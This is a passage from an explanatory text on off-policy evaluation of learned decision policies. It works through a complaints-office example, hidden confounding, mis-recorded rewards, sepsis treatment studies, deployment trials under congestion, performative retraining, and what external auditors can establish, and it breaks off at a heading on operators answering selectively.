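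The cube root of a million is only 100, so their first result is a serious obstacle only when there are astronomically many states, as when a program takes images as input. The exponential result is more severe, but Wang and colleagues give two conditions that avoid it. The first is that the logged data resemble what the target policy would produce. Their limit on the squared error contains a factor for the mismatch at each level, and these factors multiply, so over 20 levels a factor of 1.1 comes to about 7 and a factor of 2 to about a million. The second condition is completeness, which requires that computing targets from any weighted sum of the features gives another weighted sum of the features. They also note that learning from the returns of fresh runs instead of bootstrapped targets removes the exponential growth.

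### Which kind of coverage is enough

Even with unlimited data, a log that covers every feature can fail to determine the correct values in a tiny problem. Suppose the complaints system uses one weight $\theta$ and one feature, which is 0.9 for referring and 1 for the follow-up state. Setting $\theta = 1$ gives both values exactly. If the log contains the first step of many referrals but no follow-up rewards, it covers the only feature. But, as with separate table entries, these records fit every $\theta$, since $0.9\,\theta = 0 + 0.9 \times \theta$ always holds. Foster and colleagues mention a 2020 proof that this can happen with only two states.

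Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a measure of coverage that detects this problem. It applies to LSTDQ, a standard method that solves directly for the weights at which the TD errors, multiplied by the features, average zero. Write $\phi_0$ for the average features of the target policy's first state and action, and $\Sigma$ for the average product of the logged features with themselves. The calculation starts by fitting a matrix $B$ that predicts the next features from the current ones as well as a linear rule can. It then applies $B$ repeatedly to $\phi_0$, adds up the discounted results, and checks how well the log covers the total:

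$$\mu = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t B^t \phi_0, \qquad C = \mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$$

With enough data, the error in the estimated return is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ records.

In the log without follow-ups, the feature always rises from 0.9 to 1, so the best linear rule multiplies it by $1/0.9$ at every step. That growth exactly cancels the discount, so the sum never converges. The log doesn't show that the real episode ends after the follow-up. $C$ is about 0.03 if half of the records are follow-ups and about 66 if only 1% are, which makes the error bound about 47 times larger for the same number of records.

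The measure connects several older ones. When values are stored in a table, it becomes the average squared occupancy ratio, and when the features are complete, it depends on the features the target policy would visit. Amortila and colleagues also give a version that a team can calculate from its own log.

Their guarantee assumes that some choice of weights gives the true values, so it would not help with the earlier version of the complaints system that stores one value for both follow-up states and reopened files. The log covers that shared entry well, so $C$ would not indicate a problem, and the estimate for referring would still be 0.33.

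### Histories that the log rarely contains

Coverage can also look good at every step but be poor for whole episodes. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a case with two lanes that look identical in the records. At each step, an agent can continue, take an upper gate into the upper lane, or take a lower gate into the lower lane. The only unknown is where continuing at the first step leads, which is the upper lane in one world and the lower lane in the other. After that, continuing keeps the agent in its lane. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in the upper lane and 3/4 in the lower, and otherwise 0.

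The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other. The logging policy picks each action with equal probability at the first step. From then until the last step, it continues with probability 2/3 if it has not yet used a gate. After it has used a gate, it picks the same gate again with probability 2/3 and each of the other actions with probability 1/6.

As soon as the agent passes through a gate, the latest gate decides its lane in both worlds, so the rest of the episode contains no information about the first step. Only episodes without any gate are informative. With a horizon of $H$, their share is

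$$p_H = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{H-2}$$

Jajoo calculated how many logged episodes the best possible method needs to estimate the target policy's value to within 1/8 with 90% probability:

| Horizon | Episodes without a gate | Logged episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 43 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 219 |
| 12 | 0.58% | 1,110 |
| 16 | 0.11% | 5,618 |
| 20 | 0.023% | 28,441 |
| 24 | 0.0045% | 143,982 |

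Each of these totals contains about six informative episodes on average. Every episode run under the target policy is informative, so seven new episodes would be enough at any horizon. If the log recorded the lane only once, after the first step, four logged episodes would be enough.

The usual summaries of this log would not reveal the problem, because the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 at every step and the agent spends at least a third of its time in each lane. Importance weights for whole episodes would show it, since every episode with a gate gets a weight of zero, and the effective sample size would be about six.

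The paper, a preprint, describes a worst case that Jajoo acknowledges was deliberately constructed. Jajoo used ChatGPT to develop the arguments and reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, has verified the main ones. The verification is good evidence that the theorem is correct, but it doesn't show how often real logs have this structure. A team whose logging policy depends on earlier actions should check how well its logs cover histories, as well as states and actions.

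### Causes that nobody recorded

The earlier estimates relied on random referrals. Suppose instead that staff decide which complaints to refer. Referring a complaint is worth 0.9 if it is easy and 0.2 if it is hard, and half of the complaints are of each kind. Staff recognise the easy ones by a sign that nobody logs, perhaps the tone of the letter, and refer only those.

The log then shows that staff referred half of all cases and that every referral returned 0.9. The estimators from the previous section would all put the value of referring everyone at 0.9, but the true value is $(0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55$. Current decisions return 0.9 on the easy cases and 0.5 on the hard ones, which staff close, for an average of 0.70. The estimators would therefore predict a gain of 0.20 from a change that would actually lose 0.15.

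A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that the policy's value cannot be identified if the hidden factor can have an effect of any size. A sensitivity analysis therefore assumes a limit. In a common version, the odds of a referral can differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ between two cases that look the same in the log. Setting $\Gamma$ to 1 assumes no hidden confounding. The analyst then calculates the lowest and highest policy values compatible with both the log and the limit.

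For example, suppose staff are less consistent, and refer three quarters of the easy cases and one quarter of the hard ones. The odds are 3 to 1 for easy cases and 1 to 3 for hard ones, so they differ by a factor of 9. Staff still refer half of all cases, and three quarters of the referrals are easy, so the average return from a referral is 0.725. What the log does not show is how the closed cases would have done. Compared with the referrals, they could contain up to $\Gamma$ times as many poor outcomes for every good one. The lowest possible value of referring everyone is then

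$$\frac{1}{2} \times 0.725 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25\,\Gamma \times 0.2}{0.75 + 0.25\,\Gamma}$$

and the highest possible value follows in the same way, with $\Gamma$ multiplying the good outcomes instead.

| Assumed limit $\Gamma$ | Lowest value of referring everyone | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
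| No limit, returns from 0 to 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The staff's own decisions return 0.61 on average, and the lowest value for referring everyone falls to that level at $\Gamma = 4$. The office can therefore count on referring everyone to be an improvement only if it believes that the hidden sign changes the odds by less than a factor of four. The sign actually changes them by a factor of nine, and the true value of referring everyone is 0.55, the bottom of the range for $\Gamma = 9$. More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, because their width comes from the assumption about the hidden sign and not from sampling error.

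This analysis fails for the staff who never refer a hard case. All of their referrals returned 0.9, and reweighting identical numbers always gives 0.9, so the range has zero width however large $\Gamma$ is. A narrow range is a sign of a trustworthy estimate, as Steier describes it, only if the assumed limit holds, and no finite limit describes staff who always refer easy cases and never refer hard ones. Without a limit, the range for those staff is 0.45 to 0.90, which includes the true value.

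The right value of $\Gamma$ cannot be determined from the log, so people who know the work have to judge it. They could start by asking staff what they look at and checking how strongly the recorded factors affect referrals. Random referrals would make this judgment unnecessary, because the hidden sign cannot influence them. Fifty random referrals would return about 0.55 on average with a standard error of 0.05, enough to rule out both 0.9 and the 0.70 that the more consistent staff get.

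The loss of precision is much greater over a sequence of decisions. If a hidden factor makes each of ten importance weights wrong by a factor of 1.5, their product can be wrong by a factor of about 58. Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and they propose assuming that the hidden factor affects only one of them. In their example, a patient arrives at hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A condition missing from the records may affect the first decision about antibiotics, after which staff follow a protocol based on recorded measurements.

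*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports simulated medical examples in which the comparison between policies held up for $\Gamma$ above 5 when confounding affected a single decision. When confounding could affect every decision, the ranges were already uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5. The assumption that only one decision was affected is therefore very useful where it is true, but the log cannot show whether it is.

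*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses such limits to choose the policy with the best worst case or the largest worst-case improvement. With $\Gamma = 9$, an office that followed this approach would not switch to referring everyone, because in the worst case that returns 0.06 less than the staff's own decisions. This caution may also lead the office to reject changes that would have helped.

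### A precise estimate of the wrong outcome

Random referrals do not help if the log records the wrong outcome. Suppose the follow-up department enters a reward of 1 whenever it marks a file as resolved, and importance sampling, the doubly robust estimate and the system's own forecast all give an expected reward of 0.9 for referring. All three use the department's entries, so their agreement is evidence only about the recorded reward.

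Suppose the office phones some of the complainants whose cases it assigned at random and finds that the problem was actually solved in 30% of referred cases and 50% of closed ones. Referring is then the worse choice. With 100 calls in each group, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 7 points. The office could then rerun the same estimators with the measured outcome in place of the reward. This takes longer than reading a log, and for some aims the real outcome may not be known for years.

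*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that a program rewarded only for reaching a blood-pressure target may learn to give excessive doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and cause long-term harm. An evaluation that uses the same target as its outcome would count those doses as successes.

### Evaluating sepsis treatment from hospital records

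*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes several of these problems appearing together in an attempt to learn and evaluate sepsis treatment policies from the records of 19,275 intensive care patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. The reward, given at the end, was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

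The learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors usually treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records contain hardly any who went untreated. The program therefore gave a higher rating to an option doctors had almost never tried than to treatments with known poor results.

When the researchers evaluated a learned policy on 3,855 other patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments it would have chosen. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients from start to finish.

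With one of the estimators, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains how such a result can arise. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so these patients' records get weights close to zero and most of the deaths drop out of the estimate, leaving patients who were at low risk to begin with.

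Estimates from a fitted model were less noisy but impossibly high. On this scale, the doctors' own decisions were worth about 30, and a value of about 50 would mean that nobody died, but the model's estimates went as high as 70. A quick comparison with the best achievable outcome would have been enough to reject an estimate of 70.

Some earlier studies had used a simpler check, plotting death rates against the gap between the dose doctors gave and the dose the program recommended. Deaths were lowest where the two agreed, which seemed to support the program. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sicker ones.

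The learned policy also depended on how patients were described. The researchers sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy from the groups. Repeating the sorting from different random starting points produced policies that agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. Leaving a relevant measurement out of the description creates a confounder even if the hospital recorded it, and Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistic can establish that a description is complete. They recommend asking clinicians to review it, inspecting the importance weights, and evaluating only policies close to existing practice, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried".

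A later study of low blood pressure in intensive care, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, took a similar approach. Its program gives advice only where doctors had treated similar patients in different ways. The three learned policies had effective sample sizes between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. All three had higher estimated returns than current practice.

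This works well for the shortage of matching records, but it does not deal with hidden causes. Doctors who treat apparently similar patients differently may be responding to something missing from the records, and restricting the advice to these patients could even concentrate the confounding. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions for a bowel disease, acknowledges the same problem. Patients whose treatment matched the program's recommendation stayed well more often, but they may have had better care in general. The study therefore treats its policy as a hypothesis to test in a trial.

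## Trials in deployment when the system changes its surroundings

A trial can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in a log with random referrals. Suppose the complaints office refers 5% of cases at random, as before, and every referral returns 0.9. The follow-up department has enough staff to help only 40 people for every 100 complaints. At 5%, everyone referred gets help, so the follow-up state is worth 1. If the office refers every case, only 40 in 100 get help, and the state is worth 0.4 on average. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) predicts a return of 0.9 for referring everyone, but the actual return in deployment is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, which is less than the 0.5 for closing every case.

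The log covers both actions and records their probabilities correctly, but the estimate is wrong because it assumes that the outcome of one complaint does not depend on what the office does with the others. Statisticians call such dependence interference. A longer log would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

### Why randomising single cases misses the overload

At a referral rate of 5%, the referred cases all go to a department with time to spare. Raising the rate to a random half of cases does not solve the problem. 80% of the referred cases then get help, so a referral returns 0.72 on average and a closed case returns 0.5. The comparison favours referring by 0.22, although referring every case does 0.14 worse than closing every case. To measure that difference, the office has to compare a department that receives every case with one that receives none.

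*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in health programmes whose staff contact patients when the need arises. In the Kenyan programme Keheala, tuberculosis patients confirm by phone every day that they have taken their medicine, and a support worker contacts those who do not. A trial found that the programme reduced treatment failure, but a later analysis showed that support was not always available as soon as patients became eligible. HeartStrong, a programme for heart attack survivors, had no effect in its trial. A later analysis found that limited capacity affected when patients got help, and that those who got it quickly were more likely to resume their medication. The trial's result may therefore reflect the staffing as much as the programme, though patients who got help quickly may also have differed in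 other ways.

Enrolling more people can make a trial less likely to detect a benefit. Suppose a trial refers some cases to a department that can help 100 people, and closes an equal number of other cases. With 100 referrals the average benefit is 0.4, with 150 it is 0.1, and with 180 it is zero. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, those benefits equal 5.7, 1.7 and 0 standard errors. Boutilier and colleagues prove a similar pattern for queues with a fixed number of staff, and recommend that every such trial report how quickly people got the service.

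### Randomising sites or periods

Suppose the organisation has many offices, each with its own follow-up department. It randomly assigns half of them to refer every case and the rest to close every case. The average return is then 0.36 in the offices that refer and 0.5 in those that close, and the difference shows the effect of the overload. This is a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, such as schools or hospitals, instead of individuals.

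*Estimating Complier Average Causal Effects for Clustered RCTs* (2022) points out that the treatment can change who receives a service, so the recipients at treated and untreated sites may not be comparable. The organisation should therefore average over every complaint at a site, whether or not the site referred it. It should also check that people don't choose an office because it refers complaints.

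If all the offices share one follow-up department, randomising offices has the same flaw as randomising cases. The organisation can randomise periods instead, so that every office refers every case in some weeks and none in others. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes how companies treat a whole city as one unit in this way. The main difficulty is carryover, because a backlog from one week delays cases in the next. Leaving out the first days of each period reduces carryover but discards data, and some periods may be too short for the full backlog to build up.

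An analyst can make better use of the data by modeling the queue. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) considers a single queue that customers join or avoid depending on its length and a price. The usual analysis compares how many customers join at a high price and at a low one. But everyone who joins is eventually served, so the rate of joining equals the service rate multiplied by the share of time the server is busy. The analyst can therefore compare the server's idle time at the two prices instead. Li and colleagues derive several estimators from the model and prove that one is at least as accurate as the usual comparison in long experiments.

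They also show that changing the price slightly for individual customers can work as well as switching the whole system, provided the analyst uses the model to add in each customer's effect on the customers behind. This measures the effect of a small change from the current price. For the complaints office, a small change around 5% would show a gain of 0.4 per extra referral, because the follow-up department still has spare capacity. Extrapolating from that to 100% gives 0.9 again. To find a limit at 40%, the office has to test referral rates near it or ask the follow-up department how many cases it can handle.

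### Holding cases out and widening in stages

Before widening the use of a system, a team should set aside a random group of cases that its forecasts never influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores, such as a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of those women fall ill, and a model retrained on the results would underestimate their risk. As in Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, the next version learns only from a holdout group, whose doctors follow best practice without a score. Women who received a score but no aspirin can't replace this group, because the score influenced who went without aspirin.

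The complaints office needs the reverse as well, which is outcomes for cases that its system would have closed. It can get them by keeping its random referrals at every stage. Both groups describe the service at its present load, however, so the office also has to vary the load:

| Share referred | Return per referral | Average return, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.58 |
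| 40% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The best policy is to refer 40% of cases, but neither OPE nor a trial comparing referring all cases with referring none would find it. When 60% of cases are referred, the average return has already fallen by 0.10. Each referral still returns more than the 0.5 for a closed case, however, so a comparison of individual cases favours referring even more of them.

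The office could raise the share at a random half of its sites to 10%, then 20%, 40% and 60%, while the other sites stay one stage behind. It should decide beforehand how long each stage lasts and when to reverse it. It could return to the previous share if the average return at the leading sites is lower by more than sampling error, or if the wait for a follow-up exceeds a fixed limit. Waiting times matter because they can rise weeks before any case has a final outcome. With five separate comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so the office may want a stricter level for each, though it may still prefer a few false alarms to stopping late.

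A stage also has to last long enough for the surroundings to react. Suppose the office refers everyone and, as the backlog grows, the value of the follow-up state moves half the remaining distance to 0.4 each month. Referring returns 0.63 in the first month, which would favor the change if the trial ended there, but it returns only 0.495 in the second month and 0.43 in the third.

### How many cases a trial needs

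To compare two groups with a standard 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

cases, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns. For a difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives 1,568, or about 1,600. Halving the difference would quadruple the number.

The formula treats cases as independent. Cases at one site tend to resemble each other because they share staff and a neighbourhood, so each one adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance as the share of total variance that lies between sites. With $m$ cases per site, a trial that randomises sites needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many cases. For 50 cases per site and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, which raises the number of cases needed per group from 1,600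 to about 3,170, or 64 sites.

With a correlation of 0.02 between cases at the same site, even an unlimited number of cases from one site gives no more information than 50 independent ones, so each group needs at least 32 sites. Few organisations have that many. Larger failures take much less data to detect. For the difference of 0.14 between closing and referring everything, the same calculation gives 200 independent cases per group, or about 400 cases from eight sites. With so few sites the formula is only a rough guide, and a test designed for small numbers of clusters would be safer.

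### The cost to the people in the trial

Referring 400 complaints in an overloaded office earns 56 fewer units of reward than closing them. Making the same change to 100,000 complaints without a trial would lose 14,000 units. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make a similar argument for holdout groups. Inaccurate predictions harm only the people held out, whereas without a holdout group the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. Under their assumptions about how risks drift and models learn, the total harm can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$. A population eight times as large would then have four times the total harm, or half as much per person.

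But reducing total harm does not by itself justify a trial to the people it harms. Women in the holdout group for pre-eclampsia face a higher risk so that later patients get a better score. The case for a trial is strongest when nobody knows which option is better, the harm is small and reversible, and people have agreed to take part. An organisation should not withhold a treatment that it knows prevents death or serious injury, or a service to which someone has a legal right, to collect data. Nor should it overload an emergency department to find out where it fails. A trial may also harm people outside it, such as those whose reopened files go to the same follow-up staff.

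There are often gentler ways to get the evidence. If the department can help only 40 people in 100, it can choose among similar complaints by lottery, which gives a fair comparison and still fills every place. It can restrict random choices to cases on which experienced staff disagree. If it plans to introduce a change everywhere, it can randomise the order in which sites adopt it. If none of these options is acceptable, the department can give only a range for the value of the untried option.

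### Predicting the reaction from past data

Some off-policy evaluation (OPE) methods are designed to predict how a policy will change its surroundings. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which lowers the next day's return from either gait. If each day of running lowers all later returns by 5%, running earns about 157 over 30 days, while walking earns 240. But running still earns more than walking on any given day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will always recommend running.

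Their method, OPEN, assumes that returns change over time but that the way they change is fixed. Today's return under the target policy, together with the policy actually used today, has to be enough to predict tomorrow's return. OPEN first uses importance weights to estimate what the target policy would have earned in each past episode. It then needs to know how that return would have changed if the target policy had also been causing the wear. Write $\hat J_{i+1}$ for the estimate in episode $i+1$ and $\rho_i$ for the importance weight of the whole episode before it. The product

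$$\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}$$

is correct on average, because $\rho_i$ corrects for which policy caused the wear. The estimates are so noisy that fitting each one directly to the one before would understate the trend. OPEN therefore smooths them first, by predicting each estimate from the previous one, and then projects the trend forward.

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations, including one of air ambulances that become slower with use. Ordinary importance sampling became more biased as the surroundings changed faster. OPEN was generally less biased, but its estimates could still vary widely when change was rapid.

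OPEN would not work with the complaints office's log. If an episode is a day with 100 complaints, the log contains no day on which the office referred all of them, or nearly all. OPEN's assumption may also fail, since a department with a growing backlog can have the same return today as one with no backlog. The log would be useful if the office had assigned different referral shares to whole days.

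### Retraining a policy in surroundings that react

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study Markov decision processes whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use. Simple retraining may never reach a performatively stable policy, one that is optimal in the surroundings it produces. At the complaints office, for example, after the system has referred everyone for a period, the value of referring estimated from the records is 0.36, so the retrained system closes every case except for a few random referrals. Those referrals return 0.9, so the next version refers everyone again.

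Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the surroundings react smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on particular states and actions. For example, with one state, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of 0.1, the theorem requires a penalty coefficient above 24,000, while the total discounted reward is at most about 10. A penalty that large would make two actions almost equally probable, whatever rewards they earned. The condition is sufficient, so a smaller penalty may work, but the theorem offers little help in choosing one.

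*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to surroundings that take several rounds to adjust, like the growing backlog. One remedy is to keep the same policy for several rounds before retraining, so that the system does not learn from surroundings that are still adjusting. The paper's new method also pools data from those rounds instead of using only the last, and it converged faster than the alternatives in simulations.

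### Uncertainty that passes from round to round

Each retraining uses a finite sample, so each model contains some sampling error. If the model influences the next round's data, the error influences them too. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how the uncertainty accumulates. For a model with one parameter, let $g$ be the amount by which the next fitted value moves when the deployed value moves by 1, and $\sigma^2$ the variance from one round's sampling. Then

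$$V_{t+1} = g^2 V_t + \sigma^2$$

and if $g$ and $\sigma^2$ stay constant, the variance approaches $\sigma^2/(1-g^2)$. In the earlier bank example, where raising the forecast by 1 point raises the default rate by half a point, $g$ is 0.5 and the standard error ends up about 15% larger than the latest sample alone would suggest.

To estimate $g$, a team can deploy slightly altered versions of the model and see how the data change. The bank could give some borrowers a forecast of 0.20 and others 0.22, and would expect default rates of 0.20 and 0.21. To estimate $g$ with a standard error of 0.1, it would need about 80,000 borrowers in each group. If the forecasts were 0.1 apart, it would need only about 3,200, but the estimate would be less accurate for reactions near the current forecast. Gao and colleagues' method does this for each of the model's parameters, and fits a model of how the whole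 distribution of data responds.

They tested how often nominal 95% intervals contained the right answer. In a simulated loan market with strong feedback ($g$ of about 0.57), intervals that ignored the uncertainty inherited from earlier rounds contained the current round's true parameter 88.8% of the time and the stable one 92.1% of the time. Including the inherited uncertainty raised these figures to 94.7% and 96.6%. The simple recursion above predicts 89% for the current round when inherited uncertainty is ignored, very close to the 88.8% they found.

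Another test used a small language model with a fast and a slow way of answering. A router (a program that chooses between them) made five choices for each question, and the mode that gave the best answer became the router's next training label. Ignoring the inherited uncertainty made almost no difference because $g$ was only about 0.07. Coverage was 94.7% for the current round either way, and 98.6% for the stable router. Coverage of the stable router fell to 84.9% for a router trained only once, but that interval was centred on the wrong target. The paper's warning about inherited uncertainty therefore rests on the strong-feedback simulation, and a team needs to estimate $g$ to know whether the warning applies.

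### Reaching stability with fewer deployments

Every round of retraining puts another model into use. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Their procedure needs roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments to bring a model with $d$ parameters within $\varepsilon$ of stability. The data from each deployment rule out part of the remaining range of parameters. The procedure requires a convex loss but assumes nothing about how people react, so it still applies when a tiny change in a forecast makes a doctor switch treatments.

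For ten parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, whereas earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when $\varepsilon$ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. For a network with a million parameters, the formula gives about seven million deployments, so the procedure suits a system with a few adjustable thresholds better than a neural network.

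The result is usually a mixture, which picks one of several models at random for each deployment. In the earlier example, no single forecast is stable because the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. If the developer instead picks 0.49 or 0.50 at random with equal probability, about half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0. On those outcomes, using the best fixed forecast would have lowered the average squared error by only about 0.005. The mixture is therefore almost stable, but every forecast in it misses by about one half. If the reactions are weak and smooth enough, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

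### Why a stable system may still do badly

The complaints office has exactly one stable share of referrals, 72%. At that share, the follow-up department helps 40 of every 72 people referred, so a referral returns 0.5 on average, the same as closing a case. At those returns, no retrained policy can improve on the present one. The office would also average 0.5 if it closed every case, so the overload cancels the whole benefit of the department. Referring 40% of cases would raise the average return to 0.66, but that share is not stable, because each referral would still return 0.9 and a system that learns from single cases would refer more.

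Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk of illness is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A stable score might put the risk at 30%, which prompts a mild treatment that lowers the risk to 30%. The score is accurate, but the patient is three times as likely to fall ill as with full treatment.

Gao and colleagues' trained router is also stable but scores lower than it could. Its stable version uses the slow mode for 56% of mathematics questions and scores 0.45 on a measure that counts correct answers and subtracts points for length. Their figures for the two modes imply that always using the slow mode would have scored 0.71. The router is stable with respect to its training loss, which rewards predicting the winning mode and penalises large weights. The weight penalty probably keeps the router close to an even mix of the two modes.

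Retraining cannot reveal the better alternative in any of these cases, so the team has to deploy a policy other than the stable one and compare average outcomes. This is easier to do early. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people and institutions adapt to a deployed system, and that habits and dependencies can make a bad arrangement hard to leave. If overworked follow-up staff resign while the office refers 72% of its cases, cutting the share to 40% may no longer bring the return back to 0.66.

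## What an outside auditor can establish

The complaints office can test its system by deploying another policy, but an outside auditor can do so only if the office agrees or a regulator orders it. An external audit is an assessment by someone independent of a system's developer and operator, and its findings depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and do. The auditor might send queries to the running system, read decision logs that include the probability of each action, examine the system's checkpoints, training data and code, or require a randomised trial.

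### What each kind of access reveals

| Fault | Queries | Decision logs | Checkpoints, data and code | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested underestimate | Only that the system avoids the action | Yes, if the system sometimes takes the action | The cause, not the size | Yes |
| Amplified overestimate | Only if the forecast is impossible | Yes, with complete returns | Yes, with complete simulated runs | Yes, but not the cause |
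| Self-confirming forecast | No | Only with randomly withheld forecasts | The loop, but seldom the harm | Yes |
| Entrenched wrong pseudo-label | Yes, with trusted answers | Only which answer won | Yes, with trusted answers | Adds little |
| Wrong recorded reward | No | No | The definition, not the size of the gap | Only if the auditor measures the real outcome |

If an auditor submits 500 test complaints and the system closes them all, the auditor learns that the system avoids referring complaints. If the system also reports its estimates, the auditor sees 0.36 for referring but cannot learn from the system's answers that the true value is 0.9. The auditor can recognize an overestimate only if it exceeds a known limit, such as an estimate of 10 for a single reward of 1. A bank's default forecast of 0.2 looks the same whether or not the forecast itself causes some of the defaults. An auditor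 who knows the right answer to a mathematics problem can see that a model gets it wrong, but cannot tell whether training made the model worse. Auditors also cannot detect a wrong reward through queries, because queries return no outcomes.

With logs, an auditor can also see outcomes. Outcomes of cases referred at random reveal whether the system underestimates the value of referral, and complete returns reveal whether it overestimates any action it takes. To detect a self-confirming forecast, the auditor needs cases in which the operator withheld the forecast at random. For a model trained on its own majority answers, the log records the votes but not which answer was right. If staff mark unsolved problems as resolved, every estimate from the log repeats their mistake.

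Training materials help an auditor find causes. The code might contain a filter that discards referrals before training, but the auditor could not learn from this what a referral is worth. The code also shows that the reward is the follow-up department's "resolved" mark, but not how often that mark is wrong. For a bank, the code shows whether the system retrains on defaults that its forecasts influenced, but measuring the harm usually takes data from before deployment. The auditor can run several checkpoints through complete simulated episodes to measure an overestimate and see when it grew, and can test old and new checkpoints on problems with trusted answers to see when a wrong answer became dominant.

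The auditor can get the missing outcomes from a trial in which the office refers some cases at random or withholds some forecasts at random. If a policy returns less than the system forecast, the trial shows that the system overestimated it, but not whether bootstrapping caused the error. Trials add little for wrong mathematical answers, which the auditor can already find by comparing them with trusted answers. A trial reveals a wrong reward only if the auditor also phones the complainants.

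### The limits of queries

A one-time query audit describes only one version of the system. In the overloaded complaints office, retraining makes the system alternate between referring everyone and closing almost every case. Two auditors who test it a month apart could report opposite behaviour and both be right about the version they tested. More queries on the same day would not reveal the alternation, because retraining causes it.

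The choice of queries can also mislead an auditor. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 0.01. Measuring the same difference on people from other US states gave an average error of 0.13, which is large compared with a common limit of 0.2 for the difference. An auditor therefore needs a sample of the cases that the system handles.

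In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that auditors with black-box access, who can only query a system, can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can also correct the answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal signals, and outside-the-box access adds code, data, documentation and internal test results. For learning loops, outside-the-box access is often more useful than white-box access. The weights of the complaints system contain the 0.36, but the auditor needs the training records to find out that no referral ever tested it.

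Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system and work for any type of model. They also argue that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the operator gives auditors the same answers as everyone else.

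### When the operator answers selectively

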